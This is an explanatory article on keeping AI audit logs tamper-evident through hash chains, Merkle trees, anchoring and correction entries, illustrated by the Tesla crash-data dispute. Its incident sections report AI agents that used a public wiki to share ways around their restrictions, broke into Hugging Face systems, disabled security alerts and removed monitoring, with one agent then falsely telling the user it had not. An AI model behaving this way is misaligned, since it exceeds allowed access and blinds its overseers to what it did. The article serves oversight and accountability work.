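# Who keeps the record: protecting AI audit records from the party they may incriminate

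## Why does it matter who keeps the record of what an AI did?

An AI audit record is a stored account of what an AI system received, did and had permission to do, kept so that others can check it later. Accountants have long kept similar records of payments, and computer-security staff keep them for logins and changes to files. The records matter more with AI agents (models that act through other software, for example by searching a database or running code). An agent can take hundreds of steps that no person watches, and the record may be the only way to find out afterwards what happened.

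A log is a sequence of such entries. A useful log for an agent contains the inputs (the user's request, the company's instructions and any documents the agent read) and the outputs. It also contains every tool call, which is a request from the model to another program, and its result. It records which versions of the model and the rules were in force, since companies change both often, and who approved what and when. In its guidance page *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI asks customers who build on its models to preserve request and response identifiers, tool calls and their own application records after its monitoring blocks a task. An investigator can use the identifiers to match the customer's entries to OpenAI's.

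Whether anyone should believe a log depends on who fills three roles. The responsible party is the company, team or person the log could show to be at fault. The writer creates the entries. For an agent, the writer is usually the harness, the software that runs the agent and passes messages to and from the model. The custodian stores the entries, and so could delete them or refuse to hand them over.

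By default, one company deploys the agent, runs the harness and owns the storage. Sometimes it also reviews the log. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI used one of its own models to review tens of millions of interactions by its internal coding agents.

Ordinary security practice does little to stop a company from tampering with its own audit records. The process that writes an audit trail normally runs with higher privileges than the users it monitors, so a clerk can't switch it off or edit the file. This protects the company from intruders and ordinary staff, but its administrators hold the highest privileges and can still disable the process or change the record.

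### Five ways a record can fail

An invented example will serve here and in later sections. A lender uses an AI agent to assess loan applications. A woman applies, the agent recommends refusal and an employee agrees. The harness leaves four entries on the lender's server:

1. Application received, with the applicant's stated income and documents.
2. Model version and lending-policy version used.
3. Refusal recommended.
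4. Employee confirms the refusal.

Suppose the applicant complains a year later that the agent applied a policy the lender had already withdrawn. Entry 2 ought to settle the matter, but the lender controls entry 2. The log could fail her in any of these ways:

- Alteration: someone changes entry 2 so that it names the current policy instead of the withdrawn one.
- Deletion: someone removes entry 2, or the whole log.
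- Omission at the time of writing: the harness never recorded that the agent also consulted a file from a data broker.
- Fabrication: entry 4 exists, but no employee looked at the case.
- Withholding: all four entries are intact and true, and the lender does not hand them over.

None of these requires bad intent. A carelessly set retention schedule deletes entries as thoroughly as a guilty manager does, and a badly designed harness omits things nobody meant to hide. Deletion and withholding can also look the same to the applicant, since in both cases she asks for an entry and gets nothing.

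Engineers distinguish two kinds of protection for existing log entries. A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect later changes but doesn't prevent them. A tamper-resistant log makes entries hard to change or delete, for instance by using storage that blocks overwriting until a set date. Tamper evidence is usually cheaper, and it is often enough when the concern is a secret edit. If someone destroys the only copy of an entry, however, tamper evidence can show that the entry is missing but can't recover its contents.

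Most tamper-evident designs rely on the hash, a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any input, from one word to a million log entries, into 256 bits, and changing a single character produces a completely different result. If the applicant had received the hash of entry 2 on the day of the refusal, she could check whether the entry the lender produces a year later is the same. If only the lender has the hash, it can edit the entry and compute a new hash to match. Hash chains only partly fix this weakness.

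A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret key. The holder computes it from the data and the key, and anyone with the matching public key can then check that the secret key was used to sign exactly this data. A valid signature is no evidence that the data are true, because a lender with its own key can sign a false entry as easily as a true one.

### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

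The best-documented dispute over such a record followed a fatal car crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which can control speed and steering. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car struck a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

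*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, traced the data through court records and testimony. Right after the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot", which showed what its cameras had detected, to Tesla's central database. Tesla's servers sent back an automatic confirmation, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy, marking it for deletion. Testimony described this as standard practice. Within moments of the crash, Tesla was therefore the only party that, by the system's design, was meant to hold the data.

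About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's control units to a Tesla service centre for a meeting that a Tesla lawyer had arranged. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told Riso it was corrupted. The technician attested that he had never powered on the Autopilot unit, which held the snapshot. Tesla later withdrew his account and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the inspection. The victims' lawyers spent years asking Tesla for the snapshot, which the company said it did not have.

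In 2024, the lawyers were preparing to go to trial without the data. They recovered the units from the Highway Patrol and enlisted a self-described hacker known online as greentheonly. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held, but he objected strongly. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that powering up the unit starts automatic processes, possibly including software updates, that put the snapshot at risk. The two sides eventually agreed on terms, and that October greentheonly opened a forensic copy of the unit's contents on his laptop. Within minutes he found the data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot five and a half years earlier.

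What happened inside Tesla is still in dispute. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. The plaintiffs' lawyers alleged deliberate deception. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety, telling the jury, "We didn’t think we had it, and we found out we did." Tesla also said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, which is hard to reconcile with the testimony about deletion. Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that the failure to produce the data was intentional, but she ordered Tesla to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving it.

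Both sides then said the snapshot supported their case. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds of travel at 62 miles per hour, while the system planned a path straight through the parked SUV. The plaintiffs took this as evidence that the car had failed to warn its driver, while Smith took it as proof that an attentive driver could have reacted, and argued that Tesla would never have hidden something so helpful. That argument may be sincere, but nobody outside Tesla could test it while the file was missing.

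In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that it put the other 67% on McGee, who had already settled. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the award as $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The missing file may have contributed to the punitive damages, and an anonymous source with knowledge of the case told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact". But in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), two outside specialists, the engineer Philip Koopman and the lawyer Mike Nelson, pointed instead to Autopilot's availability on roads it was not designed for, weak monitoring of drivers and Tesla's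 marketing. The verdict concerns liability for the crash and is not a finding that Tesla destroyed evidence.

The judgment is not final either. Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending in its latest update, dated 9 July 2026.

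A hash on Tesla's server would have done little for the plaintiffs, because they had no file to check against it. A second copy in someone else's hands solved that problem, but it survived largely by luck. The car had marked the data for deletion but not yet overwritten them, and the police had kept the hardware. Nelson has seen insurers sell wrecked cars for salvage until the parts "were strewn all over North America". After a serious Tesla crash, Koopman advises letting nobody touch the computer and securing the memory card inside it, with a documented chain of custody. Even that may work less often now, since Tesla has tightened access, according to greentheonly, who told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

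### The wiki that OpenAI did not control

In 2026, a group of outsiders used a record that OpenAI had never held to reconstruct what its agents had done. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), the agents were doing timed web-retrieval tasks in an environment that was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. They found that they could edit DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, and used it to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions.

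SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) dates the first successful edit to 24 May and counts roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki under more than 3,700 names. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting pages in alphabetical order, so one agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen later rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published them in September with a report led by a group of independent researchers, the Nightingale Collective. The wiki's software wrote that history and the wiki's operator kept it, so OpenAI was neither its writer nor its custodian.

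The researchers still had to show whose agents these were. Some accounts had names like "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone could have chosen those. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service with many customers. Addresses on OpenAI's San Francisco network began browsing the wiki on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day, which was a stronger clue. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, only after Reuters had reported it. Within days the researchers had identified more websites with traces of what seemed to be the same company's agents, Fortune (2026) reported.

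However, an edit history shows only what the agents posted, not their instructions or their other tool calls. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described the exercise as probably a test of hacking ability, while other accounts describe web-lookup tasks. OpenAI's own logs could presumably settle which it was. The edit history is even weaker evidence of what people at the company knew. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not say when it had learned of the activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* states that no monitoring caught the episode and that outsiders found it. The visits in June make it likely that somebody at OpenAI knew well before the outsiders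 published.

OpenAI's defence is that it had classified the wiki incident differently and had not concealed it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* carried a statement in which the company said it had considered the incident similar to cases of misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from human intentions) that it had already made public, and that its disclosure practices needed to expand. OpenAI's defence may well be true, but a company that keeps the records and decides which events count as incidents also decides which records anyone thinks to ask for.

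A more serious episode came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed that breach the next day and brought in two researchers from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research to review it. OpenAI also set the terms of the review. According to Nolan, the reviewers had a window of roughly one week and a few days on site, and they could not examine a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after the window closed. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said of such reviewers that "their access is entirely at OpenAI’s discretion". The reviewers had far richer records than the wiki researchers, who didn't need anyone's permission.

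The AI system itself can threaten the record. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had switched off automatic alerts to the security team and that another had removed a monitoring integration, then falsely told the user it had not (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

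## How do hashes and timestamps show that a record was changed?

An ordinary log file looks the same whether or not someone has edited it. Hashing each entry separately helps a little, but the lender in the loan example could still remove an entry together with its hash, or swap two entries, and the remaining hashes would still match their entries. A hash chain reveals these changes by making each hash depend on all the entries before it.

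Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write the rule as C(i) = H(C(i−1) ‖ X(i)). Here X(i) is the new entry, C(i−1) is the previous link, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means "joined to". The software joins the previous link to the new entry and hashes the two together. For the loan log, this gives:

- Link 1 = H(entry 1)
- Link 2 = H(link 1 ‖ entry 2)
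- Link 3 = H(link 2 ‖ entry 3)
- Link 4 = H(link 3 ‖ entry 4)

Suppose someone at the lender changes entry 3 from "refusal recommended" to "referral to a loan officer recommended", so that the refusal looks like the employee's own idea. A checker recomputes every link, starting from entry 1. The links below are invented and have four characters each, instead of the 64 in a real SHA-256 link.

| Entry | Link when written | Link recomputed after the edit |
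|---|---|---|
| 1. Application received | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Model and policy versions | e04b | e04b |
| 3. Recommendation (edited) | 35d9 | a862 |
| 4. Employee confirms refusal | 91f0 | 0b7d |

The links match up to entry 2 and differ from entry 3 onwards, although nobody changed entry 4. The checker can see that the first mismatch is at entry 3 but can't recover the original wording. Deleting entry 3, or swapping it with entry 4, would also break the chain at entry 3.

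Comparing hashes works only if the same entry always turns into the same bytes. Two programs can store identical data with the fields in a different order or the numbers in a different format, and the hashes will differ even though nobody tampered with the data. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logger for AI agents that avoids these false alarms by using an encoding that allows only one form for each event.

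### What the keeper of a chain can still do

Hash functions are public and fast, so a more careful lender who edited entry 3 would also compute new links 3 and 4. With these stored in place of the old ones, the log would pass verification.

Nakrani (2026) concedes this about *AuditWeave*, a hash-chain logger for AI-assisted work. In 2,000 randomised trials, 500 each of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting events, verification caught every change. But the simulated tamperer never recomputed the later links, as a company that controls its own storage would. At AuditWeave's measured speed, rebuilding a chain of 100,000 events takes about four seconds.

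A hash chain protects its last entries poorly, even against an unskilled tamperer. If the lender deletes entry 4, entries 1 to 3 still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, including the last. The chain alone exposed the changes at nine positions but missed those to the final event, because no later event contained its hash.

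Both weaknesses shrink once somebody else holds a checkpoint, a signed summary of the whole log at one moment. In a hash chain, the latest link can serve as the summary. If the lender had sent the applicant link 4 with her refusal letter, it could still rewrite its own copy of the log, but it couldn't feasibly construct different entries whose chain ends in 91f0. Its signature would also stop it from claiming she had made the value up. But a checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it. If she had received link 2 instead, the lender could still change entries 3 and 4.

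### Keys that the machine destroys as it goes

An older approach protects the log on the machine where it sits. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, considered a computer that an attacker might one day take over and that only occasionally contacts a trusted machine elsewhere. The two machines start by sharing a secret key. The logging computer then does three things for each entry:

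1. It encrypts the entry and adds it to a hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to compute a message authentication code over the new link. This is a short tag that nobody can produce or check without the key.
3. It hashes the key to get the next key and erases the old one.

A hash function works in only one direction, so nobody can use a key to work out the one before it. An intruder who takes over the lender's server after entry 4 finds only key 5. To rewrite entry 3, the intruder would need key 3, which the server no longer has. The intruder can delete entries but can't replace them convincingly. The trusted machine still has the first key, derives all the others from it, and detects the damage at the next contact. A properly finished log also has a closing entry, so removing the end of the log is detectable too.

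The protection ends at the break-in, after which the intruder holds valid keys and can log anything. Schneier and Kelsey warn that an attacker might even log a fake attack hours after the real one, misleading investigators about which entries to trust. Like other tamper-evident designs, theirs can reveal a deletion but not prevent it.

The scheme has a more basic problem when the company keeping the log may be at fault. It assumes that the machine is trustworthy at first and compromised only later, but the lender controls its server from the first day. The lender can copy the first key before the software erases it, then use the copy to rewrite the entire log with correct tags. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) preserves an email in which Kelsey also warns that the method fails if the machine is already untrustworthy when it makes the entries.

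Yavuz, Ning and Reiter also object that the public can't check logs built on shared secret keys. Anyone who has the key to check a tag can also forge one, so the loan applicant would have to trust whoever runs the other machine. In the email, Kelsey credits Jason Holt with a version that avoids this problem by using digital signatures.

The scheme does little against the owner of the machine, but it is still useful against outside hackers and against an AI agent that gains control of its own log halfway through a task.

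### Short proofs from a tree of hashes

Crosby and Wallach dropped the assumption that the logger (the party that stores the log) starts out honest. In their design, outsiders keep the logger honest by demanding proofs. Crosby and Wallach trust a client only while it is submitting an event. Once the event is logged, the client and the logger together should be unable to hide or change it without detection.

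A plain hash chain makes such proofs bulky. To show that entry 2 belongs to the log behind the applicant's checkpoint, the lender has to supply something for every later entry, including those about other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs. For the four loan entries:

- h1, h2, h3 and h4 are the hashes of the entries.
- h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2) and h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4).
- The top hash, or root, is H(h12 ‖ h34), and the lender signs it as the checkpoint.

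To prove that entry 2 is present, the lender sends the applicant entry 2, h1 and h34. She hashes entry 2 to get h2, combines it with h1 to get h12, and combines that with h34. If the result equals the root in her checkpoint, entry 2 is in the log exactly as the lender first recorded it. She doesn't need to see the other three entries.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 26 levels of pairing holds up to 2^26 entries (about 67 million), and one with 27 levels holds about 134 million, so a log of 80 million entries needs 27 levels. With the 20-byte hashes that Crosby and Wallach used, the 27 hashes in a proof would take 540 bytes. Their proofs averaged 3,100 bytes, partly because each point in the tree also carried 20 bytes of search labels and each proof included a path to the newest entry. A proof from a hash chain of the same length would need 40 million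 hashes on average, or 800 megabytes.

The same arithmetic holds for newer systems. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that logs what AI agents do on a person's own computer. At 10,000 entries, each proof takes 448 bytes, with one 32-byte SHA-256 hash for each of 14 levels.

A proof that an entry is present ties it to only one checkpoint. The lender could build a new tree around an altered entry 3, sign the new root and supply valid proofs from it. An outsider therefore also needs proof that today's log extends the earlier one. Crosby and Wallach's history tree provides this by letting anyone recompute an earlier root, with later entries treated as empty slots.

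Say a regulator has a checkpoint from when the loan log had three entries, and the lender now presents one for four:

- Old root = H(h12 ‖ H(h3 ‖ empty))
- New root = H(h12 ‖ H(h3 ‖ h4))

The lender sends h12, h3 and h4, and the regulator computes both roots from them. If both match the signed checkpoints, the first three entries are the same in the two logs. If the lender had changed entry 3 in the meantime, it could not feasibly find a set of hashes that produced both roots. In Crosby and Wallach's tests, these proofs grew from about 1,200 to 2,500 bytes as the gap between the checkpoints widened from two events to two million.

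They tested the tree on real system logs from 13 servers in their university department, which had produced four million events in 106 hours. They replayed the logs 20 times to reach 80 million events. One core of an ordinary desktop processor handled 1,750 events a second, while the servers had generated only about ten a second. Signing the checkpoints took 83% of the processor's time, and moving that work elsewhere raised the rate to 10,500 events a second. The logger could produce 8,600 proofs a second for recent events held in memory, but only 32 a second for events picked at random from the whole log, because it had to fetch them from disk. Even the slower rate is enough for an investigation of a few hundred decisions.

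### Different logs for different people

The lender could also keep two logs, showing the regulator one in which entry 2 names the current lending policy and the applicant one in which entry 2 names the withdrawn policy. Each log has its own signed checkpoints and passes every check when examined alone. Engineers call this a split view, or equivocation. Bindschaedler and colleagues forked their test log at ten different points, and neither hash chains nor Merkle trees exposed any of the forks. They detected all ten by comparing the forked logs with checkpoints that the recorder had already deposited elsewhere.

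The remedy is to compare checkpoints. If the regulator and the applicant hold different roots for a log of the same length, the lender's two signatures prove that it issued contradictory versions. If the lengths differ, they can demand a proof that the longer log extends the shorter one, which the lender can't supply if the two versions conflict. In Crosby and Wallach's protocol, a client must pass each checkpoint to auditors as soon as it arrives, because a client that kept it private could later help the logger roll the log back. At least one auditor must be incorruptible.

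Zhang's program, PunkGo, can export its roots, but there is no mechanism yet for comparing them outside the computer. Anyone with full administrative access can stop the program, change the stored data and rebuild the tree. PunkGo may be enough to hold AI agents to account, which is what Zhang designed it to do, but a company that ran it on its own servers could still rewrite the log.

Crosby and Wallach point out that even a well-designed log has to be checked: "If the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected." If the logger knows that nobody will ever audit a checkpoint, they argue, it can freely change the entries behind it, and the log is no longer tamper-evident. They therefore count the work of auditing as part of the work of keeping the log.

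Crosby and Wallach suggest random checks to reduce auditors' work. These work well against a company that tampers often. If 500 checkpoints are forged, an auditor who examines a random 1% of all checkpoints has only about a 0.7% chance of missing every forgery. But the same auditor has a 99% chance of missing a single forgery, and a lender worried about one complaint may need to forge only one checkpoint. The applicant has a much stronger reason to check her own entry, but she is unlikely to do so unless software does it for her.

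### Where to lodge a checkpoint

Anchoring means lodging a checkpoint with a party that the log's keeper doesn't control. The applicant's refusal letter would be a simple anchor if she kept it. Companies that log millions of events usually need a more systematic method, and three are common.

A timestamp authority is a service that certifies that data existed at a given time. Under the internet standard RFC 3161, the lender sends the authority a hash of the log, not the log itself, and the authority returns a signed token containing the hash and the current time. If the lender rewrites the log next year, it can only get a token for the new version with next year's date. However, the authority normally returns the token only to the lender, so a lender that expects trouble could timestamp two versions on the same day and later choose which one to show.

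A transparency log is a public Merkle-tree log that anyone can read and check. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. If a lender posted its checkpoints to such a log, outsiders could see whether any two conflicted.

A public blockchain is a list of transactions that many computers store and extend together under fixed rules, so no single operator can secretly change an old entry. The lender would pay a fee to add a transaction containing its checkpoint.

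| Anchor | What a checker has to trust | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | The authority's clock and signing key | The lender can timestamp several versions and show only one |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, unless outsiders compare its checkpoints | A conflict may go unnoticed if nobody looks for it |
| Public blockchain | The network's continued operation, and the permanence of its settled entries | The checker must know which account belongs to the lender |

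Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain lets two organisations settle a dispute without agreeing on a trusted third party beforehand. This is mostly right, but the advantage is smaller than it sounds, because in their design a checker has to learn from the company which blockchain account and program are official. The company must therefore have publicly committed to them, and a company with a second, undisclosed account could anchor a second history there. Many of the cheaper networks also depend on a single computer to order transactions, though users can usually bypass it if it rejects theirs.

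The paper recommends blockchains only for some cases. According to the paper, a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and a timestamp authority or transparency log may be simpler and cheaper where two parties have already agreed on an auditor. The loan applicant and her lender never agreed on one, but a regulator could choose an anchor for the whole industry, which would remove most of the reason to use a blockchain.

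A checkpoint stored on a blockchain may outlast the company that made it, but like any hash, it can't be used to recover entries the lender has destroyed.

### What anchored logging costs

AI companies can't plausibly argue that protecting a log would slow their systems too much. According to Nakrani, AuditWeave takes 22.42 microseconds to record an event, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds it takes to add one to an unprotected list in memory. But a single call to a model usually takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so nobody would notice the difference. Checking a log of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

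For each action by an agent, Agent Flight Recorder records what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved the action, what actually ran and what changed. It also records the documents the agent had read, the versions of the code and any other agent that had delegated the task. The recorder chains these events, builds a Merkle tree over every 100 of them and hashes each tree's root together with the previous batch's hash: R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1)), where M(t) is the new root. If someone removes a whole batch, the next batch's hash no longer matches the remaining records. The recorder puts only the 32-byte hash and a pointer to the previous one on the blockchain, and keeps the contents of the events in encrypted storage elsewhere.

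The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. (The 48 microseconds is the total time, although the paper's summary describes it as added time.) About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close a batch and sign a transaction. These figures come from synthetic workloads. When Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 38 events from a real coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event.

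Anchoring costs more when a company shortens the time during which its newest entries can be rewritten. If a system records one event a second and anchors them in batches of 100, someone could still rewrite up to 100 seconds of activity. Anchoring 100,000 events this way would cost an estimated $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Batches of ten would cut the exposed period to ten seconds and cost $22.95 on the cheaper network. These estimates combine computing work measured on a test network with assumed fees, which fluctuate a great deal. The study didn't include tests of timestamp authorities or transparency logs for comparison.

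A company could still delay its anchors while it decides what to do about an embarrassing batch of records, so someone outside the company has to notice when a checkpoint is late. The recorder also protects only the events that reach it. If an agent's action bypasses the recorder, the chain shows no gap.

### Signatures that grow old

Cryptography can weaken while a record is still needed. In Benavides v. Tesla, the crash data resurfaced after five and a half years, and some records have to last much longer. Crosby and Wallach built their prototype with the hash function SHA-1 and 1024-bit DSA signatures. Researchers have since created different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and neither method is suitable for a new log today.

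RSA, a very common method for digital signatures, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number. In September 2026, researchers forged signatures for 1,024-bit RSA keys, a size that was already obsolete, without factoring the key, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026). Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that two Google DeepMind agents, working with cryptographers, repeated the attack in November and cut the computing needed for one forgery from 1,380 core-years to 391. (A core-year is one processor core running for a year.) The calculation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores.

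This attack requires the attacker to first get the signing service to answer about four billion requests to sign data of the attacker's choice. Antipov adds that it doesn't work if the signing device hashes each message itself. A timestamp authority writes its own tokens and hashes them before signing, so a customer would have trouble getting it to sign the right data. A lender that wants to forge its own signature doesn't need the attack, because it has the key.

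For old timestamps, factoring is the greater danger. Someone who factored an authority's key could sign new tokens with any date, including one from before a dispute began. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts the cost of breaking one 1024-bit RSA key at about $30 million, which is too much for a loan dispute but not for every lawsuit. DeepMind's November work also included a method, not yet implemented, that would in theory make each additional key about 30 times cheaper to factor after a shared preparation stage. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. But the US standards agency NIST, which has long ruled out new signatures with 1024-bit keys, still allows people to verify old ones, so a backdated token could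 pass an official check.

The usual remedy is to renew timestamps before they become forgeable. Someone asks an authority with a stronger key to timestamp the original hash and its old token together. The new token shows that the old one existed before anyone could have forged it. Each renewal protects the previous one, so a record can stay verifiable through several generations of cryptography, as long as every renewal happens on time.

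The deadline may come without much warning. On 2 December 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but they did not name an algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat (Stone, 2026, *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*). The day before, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) had described a quantum attack, found by an Anthropic model, on two newer standards. One of them, ML-DSA, is a signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack would take more than 2^1000 operations, far more than any conceivable machine could perform. A panel of cryptographers still advised organisations to combine methods that rest on different mathematics. For a long-lived audit record, that could mean two timestamps that use unrelated signature methods.

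Any outsider who holds a checkpoint and its token can renew the timestamp without seeing the log. But if the hash function is weakening, someone has to hash the full contents again with a stronger one while the old hash is still reliable. In the loan example, only the lender has the contents, and it has little reason to look after a record that could be used against it.

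## How can a record be corrected without losing the earlier version?

Even records kept honestly contain mistakes. A server's clock may run an hour fast, or the harness may credit an approval to the wrong employee. Sometimes an error goes unnoticed for months until an investigation finds it. Overwriting the mistaken entry in an audit record does harm, even when the new value is true.

Suppose entry 2 of the loan log records that the agent used lending policy 8, the current one. Six weeks later, an engineer finds that the server had loaded policy 8 a day late, so the agent had applied policy 7, which the lender had already withdrawn. If the engineer overwrites entry 2, every link from there on stops matching, and a checker can't tell the repair from a forgery. The overwrite also destroys evidence that the record on screen named policy 8 when the employee confirmed the refusal, which anyone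 judging that decision needs to know.

### Adding a correction

The engineer should leave entry 2 alone and append a new entry (the hash is invented and shortened):

| Field in entry 5 | Content |
|---|---|
| Corrects | Entry 2 |
| Hash of entry 2 | 5fa9 |
| Old value | Lending policy 8 |
| New value | Lending policy 7 |
| Author | The engineer's name and role |
| Time | 14 March, 10:20 UTC |
| Reason | Server loaded policy 8 a day late; see deployment record |

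The software chains this entry like any other, so link 5 = H(link 4 ‖ entry 5). Link 4 is still 91f0, so an applicant who holds that checkpoint can still verify the first four entries. The chain already fixes the wording of entry 2, but including its hash in the correction shows exactly which wording the engineer was correcting if someone exports the correction without the rest of the log. One correction can cover many entries, such as everything a server wrote while its clock was fast. If a correction is wrong, the engineer adds another.

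The lender could also append a false correction. If entry 2 had correctly named policy 7, the lender might have responded to the complaint by "correcting" the entry to policy 8. But the original would still be readable, and a checkpoint lodged before the complaint would show that the correction came later. An investigator could then ask for the deployment record.

A lender that shows only part of the history is harder to catch. Entry 2 stays in the log after the correction and its Merkle proof stays valid, so the lender could hand over entry 2 with that proof and leave out entry 5. The applicant has to ask for every later entry that refers to entry 2, and only someone with access to the whole log can confirm that the answer is complete.

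### The rule for drug records

US drug regulators have required something similar since 1997. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records that companies keep or submit under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. *Controls for closed systems* (eCFR, current to 5 June 2026) requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails and provides that record changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information." Companies must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record itself and let the agency copy it.

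The principle comes from paper records. The rule for animal and laboratory studies, reproduced in FindLaw's *Conduct of a nonclinical laboratory study*, still requires staff to write in ink. Anyone who changes an entry must leave the original legible, give the reason, and date and sign the change. Part 11 doesn't mention reasons. FDA's *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024) interprets Part 11 as requiring a record of the old value, the new value, who made the change and when, and only recommends adding the reason.

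Under the same guidance, a clinical trial's audit trail needn't include every keystroke, only deliberate actions such as saving or submitting. But if the software queries an answer and the user then changes it, the trail should contain the original answer, the query and the change. By the same logic, a harness that rejects an agent's first tool call and makes it try again should keep the rejected call.

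Since 2003, the FDA has said that it will use discretion in enforcing Part 11's audit-trail requirement, although companies must still obey the underlying rules about which records to keep. Part 11 also doesn't name a technical method. Many companies log changes in a database table to which their application can only add rows, but Buta points out in *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail* that an administrator can still edit the table directly. Buta argues that such a table isn't "secure" in the sense of the rule and recommends a hash chain. This is sound engineering advice, but, as Buta concedes, the rule doesn't explicitly require a hash chain.

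### Versions of everything the agent used

Entry 5 corrects a policy number, and a policy number means nothing to an investigator who can't find the policy. The same goes for everything else that shaped the agent's decision:

| Component | What it is | Who can produce it years later |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves | Usually only the vendor |
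| System prompt | The lender's standing instructions to the model | The lender |
| Tool definitions | Descriptions of the programs the agent can call | The lender |
| Permissions | What the agent could read or do, and who allowed it | The lender |
| Lending policy | The rules for approving loans | The lender |

The lender can hash each item, put the hashes in a short list, and record only the hash of that list in each log entry. If the lender later produces a system prompt and says it was in force on the day of the refusal, an auditor can hash the prompt and compare the result with the list. The lender must also store the texts, since the hashes can't replace them. Prompts, permissions and policies take up little space, so storage cost is a poor reason to discard old ones.

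Model weights are harder to record because most companies send their requests to a vendor's servers and never hold the weights. They log the model's name instead, but one name can cover several sets of weights. Anthropic tested multiple "snapshots" from different points in training, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Some snapshots did better on biology and others on hacking or autonomous work. Customers got the final snapshot, but many of the dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

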